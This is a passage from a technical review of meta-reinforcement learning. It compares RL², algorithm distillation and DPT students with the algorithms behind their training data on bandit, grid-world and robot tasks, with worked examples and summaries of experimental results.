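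where $\pi$ is the network's strategy. The network never sees $\theta$, so its choices can depend only on the record of the game so far. Among strategies of this kind, the Bayes-optimal one is by definition the one with the highest $J$ when $P(\theta)$ is the prior. A network that fully maximises its training reward is therefore Bayes-optimal for its training tasks.

Among all the training games that reach the same record $h$, a fraction $P(\theta \mid h)$ come from task $\theta$, because the network's choices depend only on the record, as in compliant contexts. The average reward that follows an action in these games is therefore the posterior expectation, even though no step of the training computes a posterior. The same holds for all later rewards, so a network that learns to estimate the total remaining reward also learns the value of information.

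In one recipe from Ortega and colleagues, the network outputs an estimate $q_t(a)$ of this total for each action, and training reduces

$$\left(r_t + q_{t+1}(a_{t+1}) - q_t(a_t)\right)^2.$$

The network starts by acting at random and slowly shifts towards the actions with the highest estimates, so that the estimates can improve before it relies on them.

The two-arm game shows how training on reward differs from training to predict actions. Let $p$ be the probability that the network pulls B in the first of ten rounds, and suppose that it plays optimally afterwards. Pulling B first earns an expected 7.24, and pulling A first earns an expected $0.6 + 6.48 = 7.08$. The expected total is therefore $7.08 + 0.16p$, which is highest at $p = 1$. The loss for predicting optimal-action labels is lowest at $p = 0.4$, and the loss for predicting a source's logged actions is lowest at the source's own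 $p$.

In the same paper, Ortega and colleagues derive Thompson sampling from predicting expert actions. They consider the Bayes-optimal strategy far harder to learn, because nobody can supply the right actions and the network has to find them during training. Their argument also assumes that training finds the best possible strategy. In the worst case, the number of different situations the network has to learn to handle grows exponentially with the length of the game.

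### Tests against known solutions

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested the argument on tasks small enough to solve exactly or nearly so. Ten were prediction tasks, such as forecasting the tosses of a coin with an unknown bias, and four were two-armed bandits. Two bandits gave yes-or-no rewards, and two gave rewards that followed a bell curve. Each game lasted 20 rounds, and each round's reward counted for 5% less than the one before. The reference strategy for the bandits used Gittins indices. Gittins's theorem covers only games without a last round, so the index is an approximation in a 20-round game.

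The networks were recurrent, so they processed the game one round at a time and updated an internal memory. Mikulik and colleagues trained ten networks on each task, for 100 million steps on the bandit tasks. They compared expected rewards over 500 games instead of individual choices, because several strategies can be optimal for the same bandit. The networks' expected rewards were virtually indistinguishable from the reference's. The networks behaved differently from one another early in training but converged on the same performance, and they still played well when the game went on for 30 rounds. However, this comparison cannot detect differences that barely affect reward, such as different choices between two nearly equal arms.

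The internal comparison tested whether the network and the Bayes-optimal player keep track of the same things. In a two-armed bandit with yes-or-no rewards, the Bayes-optimal player needs only four numbers: the counts of successes and failures for each arm. The network's memory held 512 numbers. Mikulik and colleagues trained a small model to translate one kind of memory into the other, then checked whether the translated memory was accurate and whether a player using it earned as much as before.

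Translation from the network to the Bayes-optimal player worked very well. In the other direction, the network sometimes played worse from a translated memory, probably because it stores details it does not need. For example, the network may be in different states after heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads, even though a Bayes-optimal predictor would be in the same state after both.

The main evidence that training produced a near-optimal strategy is the reward the trained networks earned. Accurate translation is weak evidence by itself, because on the bandits it often worked about as well for untrained networks. A large random network tends to give every history its own state, from which a translator can recover the counts.

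Later work supports the result for easy tasks but not for all harder ones. *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (Kuo, Dabney and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison on six kinds of task. RL² came close to the optimal reward on two-armed bandits, even when the arms changed during the game. It failed on an "oracle" bandit with eleven arms. One arm pays 5, nine pay 1, and the oracle arm pays at most 1, but the amount it pays reveals which arm pays 5. Unlike a posterior sampler, which would never pull the oracle arm, RL² learned to pull it first, but it did not consistently use the information.

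A similar network that was also trained to predict observations and rewards solved the oracle bandit. A network of this kind could therefore learn the optimal strategy, but RL² failed to find it when trained on reward alone.

*Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* also reports that RL² performs very poorly on several simulated locomotion and robotics benchmarks. *Bayesian Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Laplace Variational Recurrent Networks* (de Vries, He and colleagues, 2025) estimates how certain such networks are about the task they face. The networks' internal estimates implied high confidence but did not settle as evidence came in. A Bayesian learner's beliefs should not behave this way, although the method used to estimate certainty is approximate.

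### When exploring costs reward

Reward training can also teach a network not to explore. *First-Explore, then Exploit* (Norman and Clune, 2023) identifies two conditions for this failure. Exploring must lower reward at first, and it must increase later reward only if the learner reliably uses what it finds. An untrained network acts almost at random, so it does not use what it finds. Exploring then lowers its total reward, so training makes exploration rarer. Without exploration, the network never gets the experience it needs to learn to exploit.

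The two-arm game meets both conditions. Suppose the network tries B in the first round and then picks the better arm with probability $c$ in each of the other nine. The better arm pays 0.76 on average and the worse one 0.24, so the expected total is

$$0.4 + 9\,(0.24 + 0.52c).$$

This exceeds the 6.00 from always pulling A only if $c$ is above about 0.74. An untrained network has $c = 0.5$ and earns 4.90, so training initially favors pulling A.

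Norman and Clune tested five RL² networks on a bandit with 100 pulls. The first arm always gave a reward of 0.5, and the others gave 0 on average, though some gave much more. Four of the networks learned to pull only the first arm, for a total reward of 50. The five networks averaged 56.1, compared with 116.8 for UCB1 and 123.3 for Thompson sampling. RL² did well when the first arm gave 0 instead. That change only removed reward, so the networks probably failed on the original task because exploring meant giving up immediate reward.

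The same thing happened in a maze with three reward locations, each of which gave +1 with probability 0.3 and −1 otherwise. All five RL² networks learned to spin on the spot and earned exactly 0, when the best possible average was at most 0.64.

Their remedy, First-Explore, trains two strategies. One maximises the reward of its own episode, and the other is rewarded only for how much its exploration helps the first. After training, the developer picks the number of exploratory episodes that gives the highest total reward. First-Explore earned 127.7 on the bandit and 0.47 in the maze. It also beat RL² when exploring sacrificed no reward, so avoiding this trap probably does not explain its whole lead. Because the exploring strategy is not penalised for its own losses, Norman and Clune warn that it could be unsafe outside a simulation.

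*Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search* (2026) reports that a related method, which gives no reward for designated exploration episodes, helped on a task that required several rounds of searching.

An RL² network can pull one arm forever without having been trained on a greedy algorithm's logs, so over-exploitation alone does not show that a student copied its source. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) reports that language models trained on reward can also stop pulling an arm too early.

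### Exploration without a bonus

Many reinforcement learning systems add a bonus for trying unfamiliar actions. In *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, Rentschler and Roberts (2025) asked when a network explores without this bonus. They proposed three conditions: the same task recurs often enough for information to be useful later, the network remembers earlier episodes, and training credits an action with rewards from later episodes. They call the objective greedy because it contains only reward, but the third condition makes it the long-term objective described above.

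Llama 3.2, a language model with 3 billion parameters, was fine-tuned on records of random actions in three-armed bandits and small grid worlds. After each episode, a new task replaced the old one with probability $1/n$, so a task lasted $n$ episodes on average. Scores were scaled so that random play gets 0 and a player who knows the task gets 1.

| Average episodes per task | ε-greedy, bandit | Thompson sampling, bandit | Trained model, bandit | Trained model, grid world |
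|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 1 | −0.08 | −0.07 | 0.04 | −0.05 |

With one episode per task, exploring has little or no later use, and the model did no better than random play. The model also scored lower when it had less memory. On the bandit, it scored 0.79 with a context of 256 tokens (the units of text that the model reads), 0.55 with 64 and −0.05 with 32. In the grid world, where episodes are longer, its score fell from 0.67 with 1,024 tokens to 0.12 with 256.

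The third condition was not necessary on the bandit. When training counted only the reward of the current episode, the bandit score hardly changed, while the grid-world score fell from 0.67 to 0.41. Rentschler and Roberts suggest that the model's reward estimates vary irregularly with the details of the context. Choosing the highest estimate would then resemble Thompson sampling, an effect they call pseudo-Thompson sampling. In support, they found that the model's choices on the same task varied a lot between runs at first, and less as experience accumulated.

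This evidence is weak because Rentschler and Roberts filled the context with random episodes before each test. Differences between those episodes, rather than uncertainty about the arms, could have made the choices vary between runs. They also say that the mechanism has no theoretical basis yet.

The results do not contradict those of Norman and Clune. These bandits had no safe arm that the model could learn to choose instead of exploring. The training records also came from random actions, so the model could not reduce the supply of exploratory data by becoming too cautious.

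### When the tasks change

Even a perfectly trained network is optimal only for its training distribution. Suppose a network trains on a version of the two-arm game in which B pays in just 10% of tasks. Trying B first earns an expected $0.1 \times 10 + 0.9 \times 5.4 = 5.86$, so the Bayes-optimal network always pulls A and earns 6.00. If B later pays in 90% of tasks, the network still earns 6.00, while trying B first would earn an expected 9.54. Its pulls can't reveal the change, because A pays the same as before. A Thompson sampler with the same outdated prior would sometimes try B and earn about 7.45.

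A strategy that is optimal for one task distribution remains close to optimal if the distribution changes slightly. Let $\varepsilon$ be the total variation distance between the old and new distributions, which is the largest difference between their probabilities for any set of tasks. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the expected total reward of any fixed strategy over $H$ rounds changes by at most $H\varepsilon$. The old optimal strategy can lose up to this much and the best alternative can gain up to this much, so the old strategy falls short of the best one by at most $2H\varepsilon$. For ten rounds and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the shortfall is at most 0.2.

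*Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning* (Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues, 2021) proves that, for Thompson sampling, a wrong prior reduces expected reward by at most $2H^2\varepsilon$ compared with the right one. It also shows that the dependence on $H^2$ is unavoidable in the worst case. In the example above, $\varepsilon$ is 0.8, so neither bound is useful.

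Real networks can do badly after modest changes. Kuo and colleagues tested networks on a game with a tiger behind one of two doors, in which the player can give up some reward for noisy clues. The clues were right 70% of the time in training and 80% of the time in testing. RL² scored −25.6 despite the more reliable clues, while the network with extra training in prediction scored −15.9, which was close to optimal. In a second test, they trained both networks on oracle bandits whose winning arm was always among the first five, then continued the training with the winning arm among the other five. RL² adapted more slowly than the other network.

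*Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) points out that Bayes-optimal agents treat unfamiliar situations as if they knew the probabilities involved. It proposes changes to training that make agents respond differently when they lack knowledge.

A task can also change in the middle of a game. Run and Ding (2026) explain in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* that old evidence in the context can then become misleading. In the two-arm game, a network that has seen B give a reward of 0 once never tries B again. This is optimal if B's reward is fixed, as it was in every training task, but if B starts giving a positive reward in round five, the network will miss it.

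## Small models compared with the algorithms behind their data

In theory, an ideal student trained by AD on the logs of an algorithm such as UCB should make the same choices as that algorithm. An ideal student trained by DPT on optimal actions should behave like Thompson sampling, whichever compliant algorithm generated its contexts. With small networks and simple tasks, researchers can check this fairly directly by running the source algorithm on the test tasks too and comparing the results. Most of these comparisons use average reward, though, and two strategies can earn the same reward while exploring differently.

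### Odd and even arms

Laskin and colleagues made the first comparison of this kind, using a bandit with ten arms and 100 pulls. The better arms were mostly odd-numbered in training and mostly even-numbered in the test. They ran UCB on many training bandits, trained an AD student on the logs, and compared the student with an RL² network and a network they call expert distillation. The expert distillation network was identical to the AD student except that its logs came only from experts, so they contained no learning. They scaled the scores so that random choice gets 0 and UCB gets 1.

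On bandits like those in training, the AD student and RL² both learned well, but the model that imitated experts did only somewhat better than random choice. When the even arms were better, the AD student scored nearly as well as UCB, while the other two failed.

The training signals explain most of this. UCB ignores an arm's number and tries odd and even arms alike before it settles on one, so a model trained to imitate it would predict many of the logged pulls badly if it consistently favored odd arms. In RL² training, favoring odd arms increases reward, because most pulls of even arms earn less. A model trained on the experts' logs can learn which arms tend to be good, but not what to do after a bad reward. A network that chose odd arms regardless of their rewards would do better than random choice in training but worse in the test.

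The AD student therefore seems to have learned from UCB to ignore the arms' numbers. This was a weakness during training, when a player who knew about the odd-numbered arms could have found the best one sooner, but it was an advantage in the test. A Bayes-optimal player would probably have recovered from its wrong start within 100 pulls, so RL² may have learned a shortcut instead of Bayes-optimal play. The scores alone are not enough to tell, because they do not show which arms each network pulled.

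The test also differs less from training than it appears to, because the AD student had already seen some bandits with good even arms. These made up 5% of the training tasks and 95% of the test tasks.

### Students of UCB and Thompson sampling

Lin and colleagues tested both training methods on bandits of 200 rounds, with 100,000 logs for each student. The AD student was trained on logs from LinUCB, on bandits with ten arms and five features per arm. Its regret was close to LinUCB's and lower than that of Thompson sampling or greedy choice. They suspect that the network's limited size caused the small remaining gap. On simpler bandits, with five unrelated arms, yes-or-no rewards and plain UCB as the source, the regret curves of student and source coincided.

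Greedy choice lost less reward per round than the exploring algorithms at first, but its losses never fell to zero. The students' losses closely followed those of the strategies they were predicted to copy, including the higher losses early on. This is better evidence of copying than a matching total loss, which a student could also reach by losing less early and more later.

Lin and colleagues trained DPT on the same kind of five-armed bandit, with optimal actions as labels. Half of the contexts came from random pulls and half from Thompson sampling. DPT's regret followed that of Thompson sampling, which did worse than UCB on these bandits. The model trained on UCB therefore did better than the one trained on optimal actions, as the theory predicts when UCB outperforms Thompson sampling.

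Lin and colleagues varied the contexts and found that the less these resembled the contexts of Thompson sampling, the worse the students did. But even a student trained only on random pulls kept up with Thompson sampling for about the first 30 rounds, which is better than the theoretical bound suggests.

The version of UCB in these experiments has a flaw that would make a good test of inheritance. Its bonus is $\sqrt{1/n_j}$, without the logarithm in UCB1, so an arm's score stays the same until the arm is pulled again. Suppose there are two arms, which give a reward 80% and 70% of the time. In 4% of games, the better arm gives nothing on its first two pulls, and its score is then $\sqrt{1/2} \approx 0.71$. The other arm's score is its average, about 0.70, plus a bonus that is still 0.07 after 200 pulls. The rule will therefore often leave the better arm unpulled for the rest of a 200-round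 game. Under UCB1, the bonus of an arm with two pulls would have grown to 2.3 by round 200, which guarantees another try.

A model that copied this rule perfectly would give up on the best arm in the same situations. The overlapping curves are consistent with that, but they are averages over 500 games, so they don't show whether the model and the algorithm abandon the best arm after the same rewards.

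Lee and colleagues also found that, on bandits with five arms and 500 rounds, a DPT student's regret was similar to that of UCB and Thompson sampling. The student also did well when rewards were more or less noisy than in training, and when they were binary instead of normally distributed. The students of Lin and colleagues, by contrast, did poorly with shifted rewards and longer games. Different inputs may partly explain this. Lin and colleagues gave their networks the number of each round, which is unfamiliar once a game runs past the training length. In these experiments, Lee and colleagues shuffled the records and gave no information about order.

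### A student that beat the algorithm in its contexts

Lee and colleagues also trained a student whose regret on new tasks was far lower than that of the algorithm that generated its contexts. The tasks were linear bandits with ten arms and two features per arm. As in their theory, the algorithm was a Thompson sampler that treated the arms as unrelated, and each context contained 200 rounds. The student's regret was nearly as low as that of LinUCB, which, unlike the student, was given the features.

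The sampler had to test each arm separately, but the student had trained on a million examples from bandits with the same ten arms, enough to learn which arms tend to be good or bad together.

The student learned this from its labels rather than by imitating the sampler. The labels were the optimal actions, which contained information the sampler never had. According to the theory, an AD student trained on the same logs would have learned to predict the sampler's next pull, and so would have copied its needless tests of related arms. The experiment shows that a student need not inherit the poor exploration in its contexts when its labels come from another source.

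Contexts can still change the student if they leak knowledge of the task. Lee and colleagues trained a second DPT model on contexts with extra pulls of the best arm, which violates the compliance condition. They tested it on fixed records of pulls that it had not collected itself. It behaved less like Thompson sampling and more like a cautious rule that subtracts a penalty for uncertainty and therefore prefers arms with many pulls. This preference makes sense if many pulls suggest that an expert favored the arm, and the model did well on records that included an expert's choices. Drawing the same inference from its own pulls would be the self-delusion described earlier.

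### Hidden goals

To test exploration over many steps, Laskin and colleagues used tasks that, unlike bandits, require the agent to search locations for something it cannot see.

| Task | Space | Steps per episode | Reward | Possible tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark Room | 9 × 9 grid | 20 | 1 for each step at the goal | 81 |
| Dark Room (Hard) | 17 × 17 grid | 20 | 1, only once | 289 |
| Dark Key-to-Door | 9 × 9 grid | 50 | 1 for the key, then 1 for the door | 6,561 |
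| Watermaze | 3D pool, seen as images | 50 | 1 for reaching a hidden platform | Unlimited |

In the grid tasks, the agent knows its own coordinates but not the goal's. The agent can move one step in any of four directions or stay where it is. The goal stays in the same place across episodes, so an agent that has found it once can return. In Watermaze, colored patterns on the walls help the agent recognize places.

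The source algorithm for the grid tasks was A3C, in which many copies of an agent, called actors, play at the same time and train one shared network. Laskin and colleagues used 100 actors and collected 2,000 learning histories. For Watermaze, they collected 4,000 histories from a version of DQN with 16 actors. DQN learns to estimate the future reward of each action. They then ran each student on new tasks, for 1,000 episodes in the grid tasks and 160 in Watermaze.

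The AD students improved from episode to episode in all four tasks. Their final rewards matched those of RL² on the grids and came within 13% of RL²'s in Watermaze, although RL² had trained in the environment for a billion steps and the students had trained only on logs. In Key-to-Door, they came close to the best possible reward even though fewer than 2,000 of the 6,561 combinations had occurred in training.

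Agents trained by expert distillation failed to learn in most of these tasks because the experts' logs contain no search to copy. Key-to-Door was a partial exception because each episode starts at a random place, so the agent sometimes started next to the key and found it by luck.

An AD student needs long contexts and varied training tasks to improve over time. Students showed the first signs of learning when the context covered about one episode, and they needed two to four episodes to learn near-optimally. In Key-to-Door, students trained on up to 18 tasks did not improve on new ones, those trained on 37 to 151 improved a little, and the best had trained on 1,212 or 2,424. A student with few training tasks can predict its training logs by memorizing where the goals are, which does not help with a new goal.

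In Dark Room (Hard), Laskin and colleagues also made the student less certain than its source. They used label smoothing, a common training technique that mixes each correct label with a small share of every other option. If the source chooses action $a$ with probability $p(a)$ and there are $k$ actions, the best prediction under smoothing is

$$q(a) = (1-\alpha)\,p(a) + \frac{\alpha}{k}.$$

With the paper's setting of $\alpha = 0.2$ and five actions, a perfectly trained student gives every action a probability of at least 0.04. Even where the source always makes the same move, the student makes a different one 16% of the time. Part of the student's exploration in this task therefore came from the training method rather than the source. Smoothing improved learning up to a point.

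### Faster learning than the source

Laskin and colleagues report that their students needed much less experience on a new task than the source algorithms did. They attribute this to how they recorded the data rather than to better exploration, which would have counted against the idea that students inherit their sources' flaws.

When a source algorithm uses many actors, the training data contains a separate log for each one. If 100 actors together need 100,000 episodes to master a task, each log contains only 1,000 episodes. Each log still shows the whole improvement, because all the actors train and use the same network. A student that improves at the pace of a single log therefore needs only 1,000 episodes to master the task, compared with the source's 100,000.

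A second experiment used A3C with one actor, which played 2,000 episodes on each of 2,048 Key-to-Door tasks. Laskin and colleagues kept every tenth episode, leaving 200 in each log, and the student again learned much faster than the source. According to *Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba* (Beaussant and Mounsif, 2025), skipping too many episodes makes the student's learning unstable, while skipping too few means that training takes more compute and the student may learn more slowly.

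The student can't just replay a shortened log, because it faces a new goal and has to find it with its own moves. It also has less information than the source had. When an actor in the logs suddenly heads for the goal, another actor may have found it, or the discovery may have happened in one of the missing episodes. In these cases the source is a privileged teacher, in the sense used earlier.

The student can still be faster because source algorithms like A3C are slow to use the rewards they find. They update their weights in small steps, so many episodes may pass between the first reward and a reliable route to the goal. They also start each task from scratch and have to learn that it has a single fixed goal. A student trained on thousands of such tasks can learn this in advance and then locate the goal from one reward in its context.

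None of this requires a better search before the first reward. Testing whether the search improved would require separate measurements of how long each agent takes to first find the goal and how long it then takes to return reliably. The published curves combine the two by showing reward against total steps. Skipping episodes also cannot add exploration that the source never did. If a greedy source only pulls arm A, a log that keeps every tenth pull still contains only pulls of A.

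Another result suggests that students copy the source's gradual improvement to some extent. Laskin and colleagues filled the context with episodes from different stages of a source's training before the student started to play. In every case, the student improved on these episodes until it was nearly optimal, but it took longer when they came from an earlier stage. A student that judges from its context how far learning has progressed and continues from there would behave this way. But better episodes also contain more information about the goal, which could also explain the difference.

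The sources also ended with slightly higher rewards than the students. This is a small drawback, since the source needs a separately trained network for each task and the student uses the same one for all of them. The student's speed on a new task doesn't include the practice the source needed to produce the training data, which was about 205 million steps in the single-actor experiment.

The evidence suggests that the small model learns faster than the algorithm that produced its data, but not that it explores better. It most likely learns faster because it starts exploiting a discovery sooner, helped by training logs that leave out most of that algorithm's slow progress.

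### The same logs with different labels

Lee and colleagues compared AD and DPT on a larger Dark Room, with a 10 × 10 grid and episodes of 100 steps. They trained on 80 goals and tested on the other 20. In the main experiment, the DPT contexts came from random movement and the labels were optimal moves.

Lee and colleagues first gave the networks fixed records of random movement with an average total reward of only 1.1. DPT earned 61.5 on average, and when the record included a visit to the goal, it took a direct path there. AD did worse with the random records, though it did well with records from an expert. Lee and colleagues explain that AD learns to act somewhat better than the behavior in its context, but not necessarily optimally. Given a beginner's record, AD may therefore act only slightly better than the beginner, even when the record shows where the goal is. This flaw would be inherited,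 because the source algorithm was also slow to use a reward it had found.

When the networks started with empty records and explored for themselves, DPT solved the tasks faster than AD on average and reached a higher final reward than RL². DPT's advantage might have come partly from better training data, so Lee and colleagues also trained it on the logs they had used for AD. These logs came from running PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, for 1,000 episodes on each of the 80 training goals. The contexts were taken from the logs, and the labels were the actions a PPO-trained policy would have taken. This version of DPT did about as well as the one trained with optimal labels and still better than AD. Another version, trained with random contexts and PPO labels, was only slightly worse in some settings.

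PPO learns each Dark Room task in 1,000 episodes, so these labels were close to optimal. They came from an agent that had already learned to reach the goal, while AD had to predict the actions of an agent that was still learning. The same logs can therefore produce a student that copies the source's slow progress or one that largely avoids it, depending on the labels. Avoiding it requires a source that eventually solves the task, because if PPO had never found a goal in some corner of the room, its final policy would have supplied wrong labels for that task.

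The comparison was probably somewhat unfair to AD. Its context held 100 steps, or one episode, while Laskin and colleagues had found that near-optimal learning requires a context of two to four episodes. DPT had the same limit but is affected less by it, because its context does not need to show an agent improving over several episodes. However, Lee and colleagues tuned how far ahead AD predicted the source's actions, and chose 100 episodes because that worked better than 10 or 50.

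### A simpler explanation for Dark Room

Success in Dark Room may not require anything like a general learning algorithm. The tasks differ only in the goal's position, which a single reward reveals. A network could do well by wandering until it finds a reward and then returning to that place. If it also moved more clumsily when the moves in its context were clumsy, its reward would rise gradually, as in the source algorithm's logs. Such a network would fail at any task with a different structure.

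This explanation also fits the failure of expert distillation. Almost every episode in the experts' logs reaches the goal, so the network never learns how to respond when a reward doesn't appear. It might pick a goal it memorized in training and keep walking there.

The simple rule is reasonable, since a Bayes-optimal agent in Dark Room would also return to a known goal. Strategies differ mainly in how they search before the first reward, and the experiments provide little evidence about that. An agent starting from the center of the 9 × 9 grid can check at most 20 new squares per episode, so an efficient search of the other 80 takes at least four episodes and probably a few more. The students had 1,000 episodes, so one that wandered almost at random could take many times as long as necessary to find the goal and still finish with a good score.

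The bandit experiments are harder to explain this way, because a single reward does not identify the best arm. Lin and colleagues used five-armed bandits, with each arm's chance of a reward drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. If a player stayed forever with the first arm that gave a reward, that arm's chance of a reward would average about 0.67, compared with 0.83 for the best of the five. The player would lose about 33 rewards over 200 rounds, and the loss would keep growing at the same rate. The students' losses instead followed those of UCB and Thompson sampling, so the students must have used evidence from repeated pulls, at least on bandits like those in training.

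The larger tasks only partly resolve this. In Watermaze, the agent must use images to find its way back, and in Key-to-Door it must remember two places in the right order. Both require more skill than Dark Room, but once the agent has found the rewards, it can still succeed by returning to them.

Lee and colleagues changed the structure a little more in another version of Dark Room. The goal was always in the same corner, but the effects of the five actions were shuffled, so the agent had to discover which action moved it in which direction. On 20 new arrangements of the actions, DPT acted optimally after reading 100 random steps, and close to optimally after about one episode of exploring for itself. Returning to the place of an earlier reward does not help an agent that does not know how to move. But DPT was trained on optimal labels, and its tasks here too came from a single family with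 one hidden fact to discover.

### More varied tasks

Later experiments with AD have used harder tasks of the same general kind. Beaussant and Mounsif trained students on four simulated robot tasks: reaching a hidden target, pushing an object to a hidden location, running at an unknown speed, and running in an unknown direction. They compared a transformer with Mamba, a type of network that condenses its input into a fixed-size memory. Mamba did better on all four tasks. Its final reward was close to the source's on the reaching task but clearly lower on the others.

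These robots make continuous movements instead of choosing among five actions, and the reward often reflects how close the robot is to the correct behavior. Still, each task has one hidden quantity, such as a speed or a direction, and the student only needs to estimate it and act accordingly. In the pushing task, students with short contexts started near their best performance, so they had little left to learn from trial and error.

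The robot students also could not copy their sources' random exploration exactly, because Beaussant and Mounsif trained them with squared error, which teaches a student to output the source's average action. Beaussant and Mounsif worried more about sources whose performance sometimes drops sharply during training, since students might copy these drops too. They chose each task's source partly for its stability, but left the effect of the data for future work.

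In *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation*, Ma, Zheng and Xiao (2026) addressed the limited length of the context. Their method, RAD, uses one transformer to compress older experience into a short summary and another to choose actions from that summary and the most recent steps. In one test, they trained students on UCB logs of 100 pulls, interrupted halfway by 50 random actions without reward. All the students reproduced UCB well when there was no interruption, but after an interruption, an ordinary AD student with a short context had lost its earlier experience and had to explore again. RAD still matched UCB after interruptions of 100 or 200 steps, while an AD student with a long context did much worse.

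A student can therefore explore differently from its source because earlier results drop out of its context. UCB would not have tried the arms again after an interruption, but the AD student with the short context did. From its choices alone, an observer might conclude that it had learned a more exploratory strategy.

Ma and colleagues also describe AD as posterior sampling, meaning that the student infers the task and then acts as the source algorithm would on that task. UCB chooses actions using only past actions and rewards, so when it is the source, posterior sampling in this sense is the same as copying UCB.

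Their other tests used Dark Room, Key-to-Door and simulated robot arms. For Dark Room, they kept about a tenth of the goals out of training, and for the robot arms, they tested on new positions of objects and goals. RAD did better than AD on both grid tasks and generally did as well or better on the robot tasks. These results show that the students did more than memorize particular goals, but they could still have been following a simple rule of returning to earlier rewards, because each student was tested on the kind of task it had trained on. A stronger test would use a task with a different structure, for example by testing a student trained on Dark Room in Key-to-Door.

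The Key-to-Door results, however, are relevant to inheritance. The source algorithm was PPO, which had trouble finding the key and the door. Ma and colleagues gave it the last eight observations as extra input, but its performance was still far from optimal. AD and RAD earned less reward than DPT, which learned from optimal actions, and less than a method that requires the user to specify the desired total reward. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the poor source. The theory predicts this result, but AD and DPT also have different training targets, so we can't tell from the comparison how much of the gap came from the source. In Dark Room, RAD did better than DPT, so learning from optimal actions did not always produce the better model.

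## Experiments that change the logs or add planning

If students inherit the flaws of their sources, changing the source should change the student in a predictable way. Researchers have tried many such changes, usually to build a better student rather than to test this claim. A better student alone does not confirm the claim. The change may have removed a flaw the student would have copied, but it may also have replaced the source with a different one or given the student information the source never had.

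### Planning on top of imitation

*Distilling Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for In-Context Model-Based Planning* (Son, Lee and Kim, 2025) argues that students inherit the slowness of algorithms such as PPO. PPO is designed to limit the size of each update, which makes it slow to use what it finds, and a student that only predicts PPO's actions has no way to speed this up.

Distillation for In-Context Planning (DICP) still trains the transformer to imitate the source algorithm, but also to predict an action's reward, the next observation and the total reward still to come in the episode. To choose a move in Dark Room, the transformer simulates sequences of up to eight moves, keeps the ten with the highest predicted reward at each stage, and makes the first move of the best one. It then plans again from its new position. A slow learner's logs are good enough for this because an action's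 effects do not depend on how fast the source algorithm was learning.

In Dark Room, Key-to-Door and a Dark Room with shuffled actions, planning improved AD, DPT and a third kind of student called IDT, which makes one high-level decision for every few actions. The gains were smaller on Meta-World, a set of 50 simulated tasks for a robot arm, where the average success rate rose from 75% to 80% for IDT but only from 68% to 69% for AD. Across 45 of these tasks, planning raised AD's success rate on 15 and lowered it on 18. For example, it rose from 8% to 52% at hammering and fell from 76% to 30% at turning a dial.

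As a control, Son and colleagues trained a student to predict outcomes but did not let it plan. It did about as well as plain imitation, so the gains come from planning, not the extra training. But planning also helped DPT, which learns from optimal actions and so has no slow updates to copy. This complicates their explanation, because some of what planning corrects is probably the student's own error.

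Planning also leaves much of the inherited search in place. In Dark Room, imagined sequences often tie because none reaches a predicted reward, so the student makes the move that imitation favors. When Son and colleagues compared different amounts of planning, the student started planning only once its context was full, which takes four episodes. DICP therefore mainly speeds up the use of a reward the student has already found. A direct test of inherited slowness would count the episodes between the first reward and reliable success for the source and for students with and without planning.

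Son and colleagues also trained IDT on logs from a different standard reinforcement learning algorithm, SAC. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Task | PPO logs | PPO logs, planning | SAC logs | SAC logs, planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 100 | 100 | 85 | 85 |
| Push | 94 | 100 | 65 | 69 |
| Pick and place | 95 | 100 | 17 | 20 |
| Sweep | 96 | 100 | 4 | 3 |
| Insert a peg | 76 | 87 | 1 | 3 |

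The source algorithm made far more difference than planning did, and planning hardly helped the models trained on SAC's logs. Son and colleagues had not tuned SAC for these tasks, so its logs may contain few successes. That would be consistent with the models inheriting SAC's flaws, but SAC's logs might also be harder to learn from. Separating these explanations would require comparing each model with the algorithm that produced its training logs.

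### Choosing which logs to keep

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Filtering Learning Histories Enhances In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, left the student alone and filtered its training data. They ran PPO 100 times on each task and gave each run the score

$$U = \frac{\bar{R} + R_{\text{gap}}}{2R_{\max}} + \lambda\left(1 + \frac{\bar{D}}{R_{\max}}\right).$$

Here $\bar{R}$ is the run's average reward per episode, $R_{\text{gap}}$ is the difference between its best and worst episodes, and $R_{\max}$ is the highest episode reward available on the task. $\bar{D}$ is the average size of the drops in reward from one episode to the next, as a negative number. The score favors runs that improve a lot without setbacks, and $\lambda$ sets how much the setbacks count. The filter always accepts the run with the highest score on a task, never accepts the one with the lowest, and accepts the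 others with a probability in between. It goes through the runs repeatedly until the dataset is as large as it was before filtering.

On four Dark Room-type tasks, filtering raised the average reward during the test by 8.8% for AD, 9.1% for DICP and 11.9% for DPT. Chen, Zhang and colleagues then built a dataset in which 30% of the runs came from agents that acted at random. On this dataset, filtering raised AD's average reward by 27.8%, mostly because of a 90.7% gain in Dark Room.

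The AD results are consistent with inheritance, because filtering helped more when there were more bad actions to remove. But filtering also helped DPT, whose labels were optimal actions with or without the filter. That improvement must have come through the contexts, perhaps because the accepted runs more often show where the goal is. Part of AD's gain may have the same cause.

Filtering logs by their results can also introduce hindsight. Suppose that in the two-arm game the source picks an arm at random in the first round and never switches. A student trained on all its logs does the same and earns 5.00 on average. With $\lambda = 1$, the formula above accepts only logs of B when B pays 1, and only logs of A when B pays 0. These are exactly the logs of the teacher who knew B's value. Training on them raises the student's expected total to as much as 6.50, but it also makes the student prone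 to self-delusion, and the student never sees a failed pull of B in training. For tasks that change over time, Run and Ding likewise warn against removing episodes just because their reward is low, since such episodes can show that older evidence no longer holds.

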